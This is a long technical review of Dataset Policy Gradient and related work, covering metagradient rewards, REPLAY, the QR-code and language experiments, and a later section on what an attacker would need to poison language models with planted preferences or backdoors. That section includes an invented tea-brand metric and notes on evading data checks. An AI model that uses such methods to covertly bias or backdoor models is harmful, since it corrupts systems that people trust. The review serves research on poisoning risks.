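$$r_i = -\eta\, \nabla\Phi(\theta_T)^\top \big(I - \eta H_{T-1}\big) \cdots \big(I - \eta H_{t+1}\big)\, \nabla \ell(x_i, \theta_t)$$

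where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $s$. Each bracket describes how one later step alters the displacement that the example caused. If each step removes 5% of a displacement, less than 8% of it is left after 50 steps. The multi-step reward therefore favours examples whose effect survives the rest of training, which a single-step reward cannot measure.

### Computing the metagradients

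The computer finds the metagradients by working backwards through training. It starts with the gradient of $\Phi$ at the target model's final weights and carries it back one step at a time. At each step it computes the metagradients of all the examples in that batch, so the number of backward passes does not grow with the number of examples. Nudging each example's weight separately, retraining the target model and measuring the change in $\Phi$ would take 98,304 extra training runs for every update of the generator.

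The obstacle is again the memory needed to store the model's state at every step. With Adam, the state includes each weight and two running averages for it, so storing the states from a 96-step run would take over 140 gigabytes even for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that saves only some of the training states and recomputes the others when needed. It splits the run into $k$ segments and stores the state at the start of each. It then retrains from the start of the last segment, splits that segment in the same way, and repeats this until a segment is short enough for all its states to fit in memory. After working backwards through those states, it deletes them and moves to the previous segment. The result is exact as long as the retraining is deterministic, with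 the same data order and random numbers every time.

The choice of $k$ trades memory for computing time. REPLAY stores at most about $k \log_k T$ states at once and does the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For a run with about 1,000 steps, that is about 20 states and 11 training runs when $k$ is 2, or about 64 states and 3 training runs when $k$ is 32.

The method also has to differentiate a calculation that is itself a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The implementation by Engstrom and colleagues needed 32-bit arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up normal training did not support this kind of differentiation. They applied the method to models with up to 2 billion weights. Thrush and colleagues ran up to 96 steps with GPT-2 as the target model, but only one with the larger Llama model because they lacked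 compute.

Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact metagradients were often useless with standard training procedures, because they were infinite or held only for negligibly small changes. They call a procedure metasmooth if the derivative stays similar when the training setting changes by a realistic amount. To test this, they trained a model three times with evenly spaced values of the setting and compared the change in weights between the first and second runs with the change between the second and third. They made an image classifier's training more metasmooth, with little loss of accuracy, by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output.

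They also used metagradients to poison image data, differentiating with respect to the pixels instead of the example weights. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images, they cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack cut it by less than one percentage point. They had optimised the poison for a metasmooth version of training, which a real victim would have no reason to use. Under standard training, the poison still cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack was weaker there, but it tolerated some mismatch between the attacker's simulation and the victim's training.

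For text, Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose among existing examples. They started with 270,679 instruction-tuning examples and repeatedly raised or lowered the number of copies of each, according to the sign of its metagradient. A model with 2 billion weights then scored 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks, up from 35.2% when trained on all the examples, and 42.5% on a test of general knowledge, up from 41.2%. The gains are small, and the selection showed signs of overfitting to the few dozen questions that defined the metric, but the results suggest that metagradients can identify useful fine-tuning text. Thrush and colleagues take the same kind of derivative but can use it to reward newly generated text, so they are not limited by the quality of a fixed pool.

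### What Adam adds

Thrush and colleagues found that the method worked far better when the target model trained with Adam than with SGD, even for a single step. Adam changes what the reward measures. Optax, a library of optimisers for JAX, the software framework in which they trained their target models, gives the update for each weight as

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$
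$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t + \varepsilon_{\text{root}}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the batch. The hats mark a correction for the fact that the running averages $m$ and $v$ start at zero. The two small constants $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ prevent division by zero.

In all their experiments with Adam, Thrush and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.9, $\beta_2$ to 0.95, $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ to $10^{-9}$. They also used a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for GPT-2 and $10^{-6}$ for Llama. Their tables of settings do not give starting values for the running averages. If these start at zero, as in Optax, the corrected averages after one step are simply $g$ and $g^2$. Leaving out weight decay, weight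 number $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, \frac{g_j}{\sqrt{g_j^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{root}}} + \varepsilon}$$

Unless $g_j$ is tiny, the fraction is very close to 1 or −1. The first step of Adam therefore moves almost every weight by the same distance, and only the direction depends on the data. Counting one example slightly more makes almost no difference to a weight whose batch gradient is far from zero, but it matters for weights where the gradients from different examples nearly cancel out.

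The derivative makes this precise. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, which has little effect unless a gradient entry is larger than about 0.1, the reward is

$$r_i \approx -\eta \sum_j \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \theta_j} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}{(g_j^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{root}})^{3/2}} \cdot g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the entry for weight $j$ in the gradient of example $i$. Without the fraction in the middle, this would be the SGD dot product. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ at $10^{-9}$, the fraction is about 25 million times larger for a weight whose batch gradient is 0.00001 than for one whose batch gradient is 0.01. So the SGD reward favours examples that pull hard in a useful direction, while the one-step Adam reward favours examples that could tip the balance for weights that might move either way.

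This may partly explain why Adam did better. Some target metrics depended on the direction in which particular weights moved, and Adam's reward is sensitive to that direction. Thrush and colleagues say only that Adam introduces additional terms and that leaving the optimiser out of the calculation loses something essential.

The formula needs a positive $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ because the square root has an infinite slope at zero, so without the constant the derivative can grow without bound for a weight with no gradient. Engstrom and colleagues added it for this reason, and found that much too large a value made training less smooth. Most training runs leave it at zero, the default in Optax, so a victim using ordinary Adam trains with a slightly different update. The difference is greatest for weights with gradients below about 0.00003, the square root of $10^{-9}$, and these weights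 also dominate the one-step reward.

With Adam, an example affects later updates through the running averages $m$ and $v$ as well as through the weights, which are the only route in plain SGD. Ten steps after the model has trained on an example, $m$ still contains 35% of the example's original contribution and $v$ contains 60%, so the example continues to change the size and direction of updates. A metagradient through the full run includes all these effects.

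### The theorem

Improving the objective $F$ means changing which texts the generator writes, but the metagradient measures the effect of giving more or less weight to texts it has already written. Thrush and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, updating the generator using the metagradient is nearly the same as updating it to improve $F$ directly.

Suppose the current generator, with weights $\psi_0$, has written a dataset. A slightly altered generator with weights $\psi$ would write some of these texts more often and others less often. To imitate it without generating anything new, one can keep the old dataset and weight each text by the ratio of its new and old probabilities:

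$$F'(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_{\psi_0}}\big[\Phi(A(w, D))\big] \quad \text{where} \quad w_i = \frac{\pi_\psi(x_i)}{\pi_{\psi_0}(x_i)}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $F'$ at $\psi = \psi_0$, where every weight equals 1, is

$$\nabla F'(\psi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_{\psi_0}}\Big[\sum_i r_i\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(x_i)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with metagradients as rewards, so on average the method follows $\nabla F'$ exactly. Theorem 3.1 bounds its distance from the gradient one actually wants. If the target model trains with SGD, then

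$$\sup_{\psi_0} \big\lVert \nabla F(\psi_0) - \nabla F'(\psi_0) \big\rVert = O\!\left(\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\right)$$

The left side is the largest gap between the two gradients over all generators. On the right, $\eta$ is the target model's learning rate, $B$ is its batch size and $T$ is the length of its training. The $O$ means the gap is at most some constant times the expression in brackets.

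The gap exists because weighting a text has a slightly different effect from writing it more often. If a text makes up 1% of the generator's output and becomes 10% more likely, it would make up 1.1% of a new dataset. In the old dataset, it still makes up 1% but has a weight of 1.1. The average gradient is the same for both datasets, but the noise in SGD depends on the squares of the gradients. The text contributes to these in proportion to 1.1% in the new dataset and 1.21% (1% × 1.1²) in the old one. The term $\sqrt{\eta T}$ limits how much this difference in noise can add up to over the training run.

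The term $\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2}$ comes from the method of proof. Two smooth random processes are easier to compare than two sequences of separate training steps, so the proof replaces each training run with a continuous process. This approximation improves with smaller steps and larger batches.

The theorem's statement defines $T$ as the number of steps, but its proof uses $T$ for that number times the learning rate. For 96 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $\sqrt{\eta T}$ is about 0.02 under the first definition and 0.00005 under the second. Neither number estimates the actual error, because the bound's constant could be large. Under both definitions, a lower learning rate tightens the bound and longer training loosens it.

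The proof of the bound requires the training loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), so that two training runs with the same average gradient cannot drift apart and small differences in noise stay small. A language model's loss is not convex, and runs that start close together can end far apart. The proof also requires the gradient noise to have some minimum strength in every direction, which is a strong condition for a model with over a hundred million weights. It covers only a simplified version of the method that uses a plain policy gradient instead of GRPO and SGD instead of Adam.

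That last substitution matters most because SGD did poorly in the experiments. The theorem gives a good reason to expect metagradients to work as rewards, but it doesn't explain why they worked with Adam and not with SGD. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam but have not proved it. The theorem also covers only the direction of a single update, so it does not guarantee that repeated updates will produce a generator that scores well on the metric, or one whose text still reads normally.

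## What the generated data did to the models trained on them

Thrush and colleagues tested Dataset Policy Gradient on five targets, three concerning the weights of GPT-2 and two concerning how well Llama 3.2 predicts certain texts. The targets were deliberately odd because the aim was to find out how precisely training text can control a model. The target model trained only on the generator's output, except in one follow-up that mixed in some ordinary web text. These conditions were favourable, because a poisoner's examples would usually be mixed with far more clean data.

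### A QR code in the weights

The first target was an arbitrary QR code of 21 by 21 squares, which Thrush and colleagues wanted to encode in the last layer of GPT-2. This layer is a matrix of about 39 million weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. They matched each square of the code to a weight in the 21 by 21 block in the matrix's upper left corner. They wanted training to raise the weights matched to squares of one colour and lower those matched to squares of the other.

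Write $Y$ for the code as a grid of 1s and −1s, $P_i$ for the block before training and $P_c$ for the block afterwards. The loss was

$$\text{mean}\Big(\ln\big(1+e^{-20\,Y\odot(P_c-P_i)}\big)\Big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the target metric $\Phi$ is the negative of this loss. A weight that moves in the right direction makes its own term smaller. To see the picture, one subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the signs.

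This was the largest experiment, with 200 generator updates. After GPT-2 was trained for 96 steps on the finished generator's output, GPT-2's weights contained a scannable QR code. Thrush and colleagues show one passage from this output, which opens like an ordinary biography.

This result is striking, but it comes from a single run. Thrush and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat it, or to run separate tests on unseen articles while the generator was training. Their settings also imply that the generator rephrased the same 24,576 articles in every round. They report that the QR code scanned but give no count of wrong squares. A code with errors could still scan, because QR codes carry spare data that lets a scanner read them with roughly 7–30% of the data damaged, depending on the type.

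Also, only someone with GPT-2's original weights can see the picture. At the learning rate used, 96 steps of Adam can move a weight by only about 0.0005. The experiment did not test whether such small changes affected the text GPT-2 generates.

### Removing parts of the method

A smaller picture let Thrush and colleagues run more experiments. They drew the number 67 on a grid of 6 by 7 squares and tried to write it into the corner of the same matrix. Random changes to the weights would get about 21 of the 42 squares right. This time they tested each generator on articles it had not seen in training.

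The researchers compared versions of the metagradient that covered 96 steps, 8 steps and one step of the target model's training. They gave these versions 40, 480 and 3,840 generator updates respectively, to keep each version's total at about 3.9 million rephrasings. To test each version, they trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on new output and counted the correct squares.

Only the 96-step version with Adam produced a perfect 67, on its second attempt. The first came close, so they trained the generator again with a different random sample of articles. The loss may be part of the difficulty. It is almost linear for changes as small as 0.0005, so pushing a correct square further reduces it nearly as much as fixing a wrong one.

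The versions with fewer steps still worked to some extent. Thrush and colleagues describe the link between the number of steps and the final score as weak, although more steps generally made the results more stable. This matters because the one-step version avoids differentiating through a long run, which takes a lot of compute.

The choice of optimiser mattered much more. The method failed to produce the pattern when SGD replaced Adam, even though up to 14 learning rates were tried for SGD and Adam was not tuned. A baseline that used the metric itself as the same reward for every text in a dataset also failed.

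They show four rephrasings of one article, about a German rally co-driver, from different points in the training of the successful kind of generator. Most of the text is readable, but it has flaws:

- After 4 updates, a fragment of program code appears in the middle of a sentence.
- After 16, the generator replies that it cannot see an article and asks for one.
- After 28, it calls the driver a firefighter.
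- After 40, when training ended, it writes a fluent short biography, but opens by offering to correct some errors and clarify some points.

A model with a billion weights makes mistakes like these anyway, and the samples don't show how many the optimisation caused. Nothing in the samples suggests a pattern in the weights. But the evidence that the text looks normal is a few samples and the researchers' own reading. They did not measure the text's quality or ask independent readers to compare it with text from an untrained generator.

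The third target was a lower $\ell^2$ norm for the whole matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Thrush and colleagues used a quarter as many generator updates as for the 67. Adam was again the only optimiser to make reasonable progress, and here the one-step version stopped improving early. The reductions were small, partly because 96 steps cannot move the weights far.

The generated text became unreadable. In samples from the 8-step version, the rally driver's biography was already garbled after 8 updates, and by the 48th it was a string of unrelated words, foreign characters and bits of code. The drift penalty was set to zero, so nothing in the training discouraged this. It is unclear why the 67 left the text readable and the norm did not. One possible reason is that the 67 involved 42 weights and the norm involves about 39 million, so the generator may have had to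 change its writing much more for the norm.

### Four languages

The fourth target was how well a model predicts text in another language. Thrush and colleagues used translations of LAMBADA, a collection of story passages, into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and trained one generator per language. The target model was now the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2, and the metagradient covered a single training step on 1,024 rephrasings. All the articles were in English.

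According to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model that classified their output, the generators learned to write in the target language with Adam but not with SGD. Three other baselines replaced the metagradient with a direct measure of the text, such as its similarity to the LAMBADA passages or the probability that fastText, a language classifier, gave to the target language. The fastText reward pushed one generator towards Spanish, but it soon wrote little except the words for "the year in the year", over and over. Repetitive text can score highly on a classifier, but it gets a lower reward from a metagradient because training on it does not make a model much better at predicting Spanish stories.

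Thrush and colleagues then trained models on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured their perplexity on LAMBADA passages that were not used in the optimisation. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 204 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 204 equally likely options.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian | German (base) | Spanish (base) | French (base) | Italian (base) |
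|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 | 93 | 163 | 65 | 89 |
| Ordinary web text | 126 | 210 | 90 | 133 | 92 | 161 | 64 | 88 |
| Untrained generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 | 89 | 145 | 59 | 83 |
| Metagradients, Adam | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 | 35 | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Metagradients, SGD | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 | 61 | 34 | 31 | 54 |
| One reward per dataset | 132 | 229 | 97 | 138 | 86 | 151 | 60 | 81 |
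| fastText reward | 128 | 368 | 91 | 211 | 92 | 311 | 64 | 127 |
| LAMBADA itself | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 14 | 19 |

The first four columns of numbers are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2, and the last four are for its base version. For Spanish, the Adam generator's data cut the instruction-tuned model's perplexity from 204 to 31, while training directly on LAMBADA passages cut it to 18.

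These tests differed from the conditions of the optimisation in several ways. The generators had been rewarded based on one training step, whereas training on 10 million tokens took about 150. About a tenth of the training text was ordinary web text. The new runs used PyTorch instead of JAX, and the evaluation software calculated perplexity slightly differently from $\Phi$. The effect persisted despite these differences, and it also appeared in the base model, which no generator had been trained against.

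This is encouraging for a poisoner, but less so than it first appears, because the instruction-tuned model is a further-trained copy of the base model, so the two share an architecture and a tokenizer and have similar weights. Spanish text would also teach Spanish to almost any language model. A hidden effect that depends on the exact weights of one model might not transfer nearly as well, and Thrush and colleagues did not test whether the QR code or the 67 would transfer to a different model.

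A reader would notice these datasets at once. In the Spanish samples, the generator picked up LAMBADA's storytelling style before its language. After 59 updates, it had turned an article about an Armenian politician into a scene of dialogue between invented characters, still in English. By the 89th update it was mixing Spanish and English, and by the 119th it wrote mostly Spanish.

The SGD-trained generators never learned to write in the target language, yet their data cut the instruction-tuned model's Spanish perplexity from 204 to 54. In their introduction, Thrush and colleagues write that data from such generators did not make the target model do well on the metric, even when the model then trained with Adam. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, which come from runs of that kind. Data from the untrained generator slightly raised Spanish perplexity, so training on just any rephrased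 Wikipedia text cannot explain the drop.

The order in which the Adam generator learned suggests an explanation. If the SGD generators also picked up the style of the stories, their text could help a model predict stories in any language. Thrush and colleagues did not test this, and they show no samples from these generators. This result comes closer than their others to indirect poison that changes what a model predicts, because someone searching the data for Spanish would have found little or none.

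### An identifier the generator never saw

The last target was a random identifier of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. There are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such strings. The metric was the target model's loss on this string, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the generator's early output.

With Adam, the generator learned to write out the identifier, and samples from different stages suggest that it did so in steps. After 109 updates, it produced rows of zeros with hyphens where such identifiers have them. After 159, it wrote strings that shared several parts with the target, and by the 209th it had the whole identifier. Text that resembles the identifier makes the target model slightly better at predicting it, so the metagradient can reward partial matches long before any text is fully correct. With SGD, or with a single reward for each dataset, the generator never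 produced any part of the identifier more often than before.

Thrush and colleagues scored the generator's output in this experiment but did not report whether a model trained on it could recite the identifier. The output was even less subtle than the Spanish stories. The identifier appeared at the top of the text, followed by the solution to an unrelated algebra problem, and the Wikipedia article was missing.

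The simplest way to teach a model a language or an identifier is to show it text containing that language or identifier, and training led the generator to write such text. The generator had no such shortcut with the QR code and the 67, because no sentence spells out a pattern of weights. Those were the only two targets that produced text resembling normal rephrasings. An attacker who wants to plant an opinion would be closer to the language case, and the generator will probably learn to state the opinion unless something prevents it.

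### Preferences and harmful behaviours

None of the five experiments planted an opinion, a bias or a harmful behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried to do so in November 2026, using Dataset Policy Gradient as one of four methods to build their test collection. Two of their eight behaviours were preferences: steering people towards academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. The others included threatening the user and answering as if from the nineteenth century.

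Whether an answer shows a preference is a matter of judgement, and a judgement has no gradient. Ye and colleagues therefore prepared two kinds of reference answer for each test question $x$. Answers $y^+$ clearly showed the behaviour, and answers $y^-$ were neutral. The target metric was

$$\Phi(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_M(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_M(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

with the log-probabilities averaged over tokens. It rises as the model $M$ comes to favour the first kind of answer over the second.

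The generator, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, rewrote answers to real questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A rewrite that contained any word from a list related to the behaviour received no more reward than one the software could not read, so the generator could not raise its reward by using those words as a shortcut. The rewards came from a single training step with a variant of the Adam optimiser.

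The generated data modestly increased the models' preference for academic careers. Another model graded each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (no sign of the preference) to 1 (a clear preference). In preliminary runs, models fine-tuned on data from the trained generator averaged 0.156, compared with 0.04–0.05 for those fine-tuned on data from the untrained generator. An average of 0.156 could mean a clear recommendation of academia in about one answer out of six, or a weaker leaning in about three out of ten. When the metric included only the $y^+$ answers, the average was 0.095.

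The choice of text to rewrite mattered more than the metric. When the generator rewrote answers from two general collections of chatbot training data instead of Stack Exchange, the grades were 0.029 and 0.034, no better than without training the generator. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that an attacker could not take just any popular dataset and expect a generator to introduce a bias into it.

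The metric $\Phi$ rose over the 100 generator updates for all eight behaviours, but the behaviours peaked early, between the 20th and 50th update for seven of them. For academic careers, the average grade fell from 0.163 at its peak to 0.077 at the end. The peak figures are somewhat inflated, because each is based on only three datasets. Still, the drop shows that making a few reference answers more likely is an imperfect substitute for changing how a model behaves. Training length may have contributed, since the metric measured the model after one training step and the tests fine-tuned it for about 75.

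For each behaviour, Ye and colleagues drew 256 datasets from the best version of the generator, 2,048 in all, and 882 of them passed their checks. This count probably overstates the method's success, because they later found that ordinary fine-tuning data alone could push some behaviours over the original threshold. They tightened the rule for a second release. The comparison with the untrained generator is better evidence, but they report it for only one behaviour. The reference answers were also written for the same questions later used as the test, so the bias might be weaker on other questions.

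Three language models had to pick, from a list of eight, the behaviour each dataset would cause. They did worse on data from Dataset Policy Gradient than on data from the other methods, except for one method with only four datasets. Weak effects may explain some of this difficulty, because a dataset that barely changes a model offers little to detect.

Of the datasets that passed the checks, 72% also raised the behaviour in all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion weights. That figure combines all four methods, and Dataset Policy Gradient supplied only 13% of the datasets, so its own rate could be quite different.

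Neither team tried to plant a backdoor, so it is still unknown whether the method can produce one that works.

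## What an attacker would need to turn the method into a poisoning attack

Thrush and colleagues warned that adversaries could use Dataset Policy Gradient to craft subtle poisoning attacks, but they did not build one. As of December 2026, the test collection by Ye and colleagues appears to be the only published work that applies the method to behaviours. It includes a metric for a behaviour, which is one thing an attacker would need. But Ye and colleagues chose the victim's model and training settings themselves, trained each model on the generated data alone, and did not try to get past a defence.

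### A metric for a preference

Suppose someone wants a model to recommend Northleaf, an invented brand of tea, over two invented rivals. For each of $K$ test prompts $x_k$, let $y_k^+$ be the answer that names Northleaf, and let $y_{k,1}^-$ and $y_{k,2}^-$ be the answers that name the rivals. A suitable metric is the mean log-probability of the favoured answer minus that of its rivals:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log p_\theta(y_k^+ \mid x_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{2}\log p_\theta(y_{k,m}^- \mid x_k)\Big]$$

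This example uses two prompts, one asking for a tea for the office and one for a tea for cold mornings. Before fine-tuning, the model answers the office prompt with Northleaf 2% of the time and with the two rivals 10% and 5% of the time. The log-probability of Northleaf is −3.91 and the rivals average −2.65, a difference of −1.26. The difference for the cold mornings prompt is −1.73, so $\Phi$ is about −1.50. The table compares this model with two that fine-tuning might produce.

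| Model | Office: Northleaf | Office: rivals | Cold mornings: Northleaf | Cold mornings: rivals | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 10%, 5% | 1% | 8%, 4% | −1.50 |
| A | 20% | 10%, 5% | 10% | 8%, 4% | 0.80 |
| B | 2% | 1%, 0.5% | 1% | 0.8%, 0.4% | 0.80 |

Models A and B have the same score, but model A recommends Northleaf ten times as often as before, while model B recommends it no more often than before and has only stopped naming the rivals. Even model A might look unchanged to users whose software always picks the most likely answer. If most of the remaining probability belongs to one stock answer that names no brand, the software will still give that answer.

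Longer answers add another problem. The score for a 100-word reference answer is based on the probability of each token, calculated as if the model had already written the earlier ones. Training can raise that score by making the end of the answer easier to predict, while the model remains very unlikely to begin such an answer by itself. This may partly explain why the metric in the experiments by Ye and colleagues kept rising after the behaviour had started to fade.

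After every ten updates to the generator, the researchers used it to produce three datasets, fine-tuned a model on each, and had another model grade the fine-tuned model's free-form answers. They kept the version of the generator that did best. The reference answers were easy to get, since a language model without safety training wrote most of them and a second model picked four of each kind per question. An attacker can therefore write a usable metric for a preference, but would also need a copy of the victim's model, or something close to it, to find out when to stop training the generator.

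### The victim's other data

In the published experiments, the target model used for the rewards trained on nothing but the generator's output. A poisoner would usually supply a small part of a larger dataset. Let $P$ be the poison set and $C$ the clean data, so that the training run becomes $A(w, P \cup C)$. Only the attacker's examples need weights, and one SGD step with a batch of $B$ examples becomes

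$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i \in P_t} w_i\,\nabla \ell(x_i,\theta_t) + \sum_{j \in C_t} \nabla \ell(c_j,\theta_t)\Big)$$

where $P_t$ and $C_t$ are the poisoned and clean examples in that batch. The reward is still the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $w_i$. But the attacker can't compute it without choosing a $C$, a poisoned fraction and an order for the examples, and someone who only publishes a dataset has to guess all three.

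With Adam, a wrong guess about the clean data could matter a great deal. The one-step reward depends mostly on weights for which the batch's gradient is close to zero, and if 1% of the data is poisoned, the clean examples almost entirely determine which weights those are. Suppose the poisoned examples have an average gradient of 0.001 for some weight and the clean ones average zero, so the batch gradient is 0.00001. If the clean examples in fact average 0.001 too, the batch gradient is 0.001, and the sensitivity of Adam's step to a poisoned example falls by a factor of about 27,000 (with the constants that Thrush and colleagues used). An attacker who guessed wrong could therefore optimise the poisoned examples entirely for weights that they cannot change.

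Simulating the clean data also increases the compute needed for each reward. To reward 98,304 texts at a poisoned fraction of 1%, the attacker would have to train the target model on 9.8 million texts. In a run of the original size, only about 980 of the texts would be the attacker's.

The experiments provide little evidence of how serious these problems are. In the language tests by Thrush and colleagues, the effect persisted when some ordinary web text was mixed in, but the generator still supplied about nine tenths of the data. Nobody has published a run in which the optimisation included the clean data, or one in which the generated text was a small minority.

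### The victim's model and settings

Computing a metagradient requires the target model's weights. If the target is closed, the attacker would have to optimise against an open model and hope the effect transfers. The effect transferred between some related models in both sets of experiments, but the best evidence for Dataset Policy Gradient comes from data written openly in another language.

An attacker must also guess how the victim will train. Ye and colleagues computed their rewards with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then tested the data with LoRA matrices of the same size and the same learning rate, including on the five other models. They therefore tested transfer to other models, but not to other training settings.

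Sun and colleagues planted content in poems without using gradients, and their results suggest that training settings the attacker does not control can matter more than the model. Their poison had an average success rate of 43.1% when the victim used LoRA, but only 4.7% when the victim trained all the weights. They think LoRA gives the poison more influence by confining the changes to a small set of directions, but the full fine-tuning runs also used a tenth of the learning rate, which could explain part of the gap. In a separate test on three models, success fell from 38.6% to 17.7% when the loss covered the prompts as well as the responses.

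An attack that plants a pattern in the weights, such as the QR code, would fail under the wrong training setting. If the victim used LoRA and left the last layer frozen, the model could not acquire the QR code at all. Planting a behaviour depends less on the setting, because many different changes to the weights can produce the same behaviour.

The length of training also matters, because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes that the effects of Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to edit training data, shrink further when language models train for longer. Results can vary even with an identical recipe. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned fresh models on 540 datasets found by another of their search methods, only 66% of the datasets passed the test for the intended behaviour again. Those that failed mostly had weak effects to begin with, with a median first grade of 0.089, against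 0.103 for those that passed again.

An attacker could try to allow for all this by averaging the rewards over many plausible victims, as Huang and colleagues did with their 24 stand-in models for image poisoning. In symbols, the goal would be

$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{C,\,s}\,\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \pi_\psi}\big[\Phi(A_s(P \cup C))\big]$$

where $s$ stands for the victim's model and settings. Each extra victim adds another simulated training run to every update. The averaging would also favour text that works moderately well on many models over text that exploits the quirks of one. That might push the generator back towards stating the behaviour openly, since open statements work on almost any model.

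### The cost of the search

The QR code took about 19.7 million rephrasings, or up to 2.5 billion tokens, and GPT-2 had to be trained on all of them. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Most individuals could not run the same search against a model with 8 billion weights, but a well-funded group could.

Planting a preference took far less computation. Ye and colleagues used 51,200 rewrites for each behaviour (512 per update for 100 updates), 384 times fewer than for the QR code, and differentiated through only one training step. The regular tests added about 30 short fine-tuning runs per behaviour. The generator and the target model each had 1.7 billion weights.

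Ye and colleagues also tried a search without gradients, which they call data evolution. One language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and another writes the data. The researchers fine-tune a model on each dataset, grade the result, and have the first model make small edits to the best descriptions. This took about 24,000 fine-tuning runs per behaviour. Data evolution contributed 2,235 datasets to the collection and Dataset Policy Gradient contributed 882, but the comparison is loose. Data evolution also had to satisfy judges who scored how natural and innocent the data looked, and the researchers did not try to give the methods equal budgets. Still, the gap in fine-tuning runs is large enough to suggest that gradients greatly reduce the compute this kind of search needs. Compute is probably not what would stop an attacker who wanted a mild bias in a small open model.

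### Keeping the text natural

$\Phi$ does not depend on whether the training text makes sense, so the generator that Thrush and colleagues trained to shrink a weight matrix could end up producing gibberish.

An attacker would therefore have to reward natural text separately. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) does this for a harmless purpose, training a generator to rewrite documents so that a model can learn more from a limited supply of them. The reward combines each text's estimated influence on the model with separate scores for language quality and faithfulness to the source document. An attacker could use the same combination, but it would penalise some of the texts that move the metric most, because they will score badly on quality. Nobody has measured how much of a planted behaviour would remain without those texts.

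Ye and colleagues relied on their lists of forbidden words instead. For the preference for academic careers, the list had eight entries, including "professor" and "research". A rewrite could still have expressed the idea in other words, for example by praising universities, because "university" was not on the list. They report that Dataset Policy Gradient and the evolutionary search consistently found datasets that a language model rated as natural. That is encouraging for an attacker, although the gradient-trained data also had modest effects.

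### What attackers achieve without gradients

Optimising the examples is only worthwhile if it works better than writing the behaviour into them directly, which already works well. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write training examples for a backdoor that makes a model recommend a brand, for example a particular burger chain when a prompt mentions fast food. A second pass rewrote or discarded awkward examples. Adding 10 examples (1% of the data) gave success rates of 31–61% on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and adding 200 (20%) gave 94–96%.

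Biases can be harder to plant than recommendations. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tried to make a version of Llama 2 speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison 5% to 100% of the data. In some attacks the subject itself serves as the trigger, so any question about it should bring out the bias. Another language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13.

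The strongest of these attacks used answers written by GPT-4 on instructions to be negative. With 5% of the data poisoned, it raised the score to 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI. When Llama wrote the biased answers itself, the scores at 5% stayed between 0.11 and 0.15. They were no higher when half the data was poisoned, but reached 0.24, 0.44 and 0.58 when there was no clean data left. So with some of the data clean, one set of openly negative answers worked and another did not. The choice of text evidently matters, and this is what gradients are meant to improve. (The two attacks also used different training code, so the text may not account for the whole difference.)

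The attacks produced little measurable positive bias. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. This is weak evidence that positive bias is hard to plant, because the clean model was already so favourable that a negativity scale left almost no room to measure more praise.

The table sets these attacks beside the best-documented preference from Dataset Policy Gradient. The measures differ, so only the broad pattern is informative.

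| Work | Planted behaviour | Poisoned fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A kind of content in poems, no trigger | About 1% | 38.8% on average, 91.5% at best |
| Li and colleagues | Brand recommendation, with a trigger | 1% | 31–61% |
| Das and colleagues | Negative view of a subject | 5% | Negativity of 0.25–0.51, up from 0.13 |
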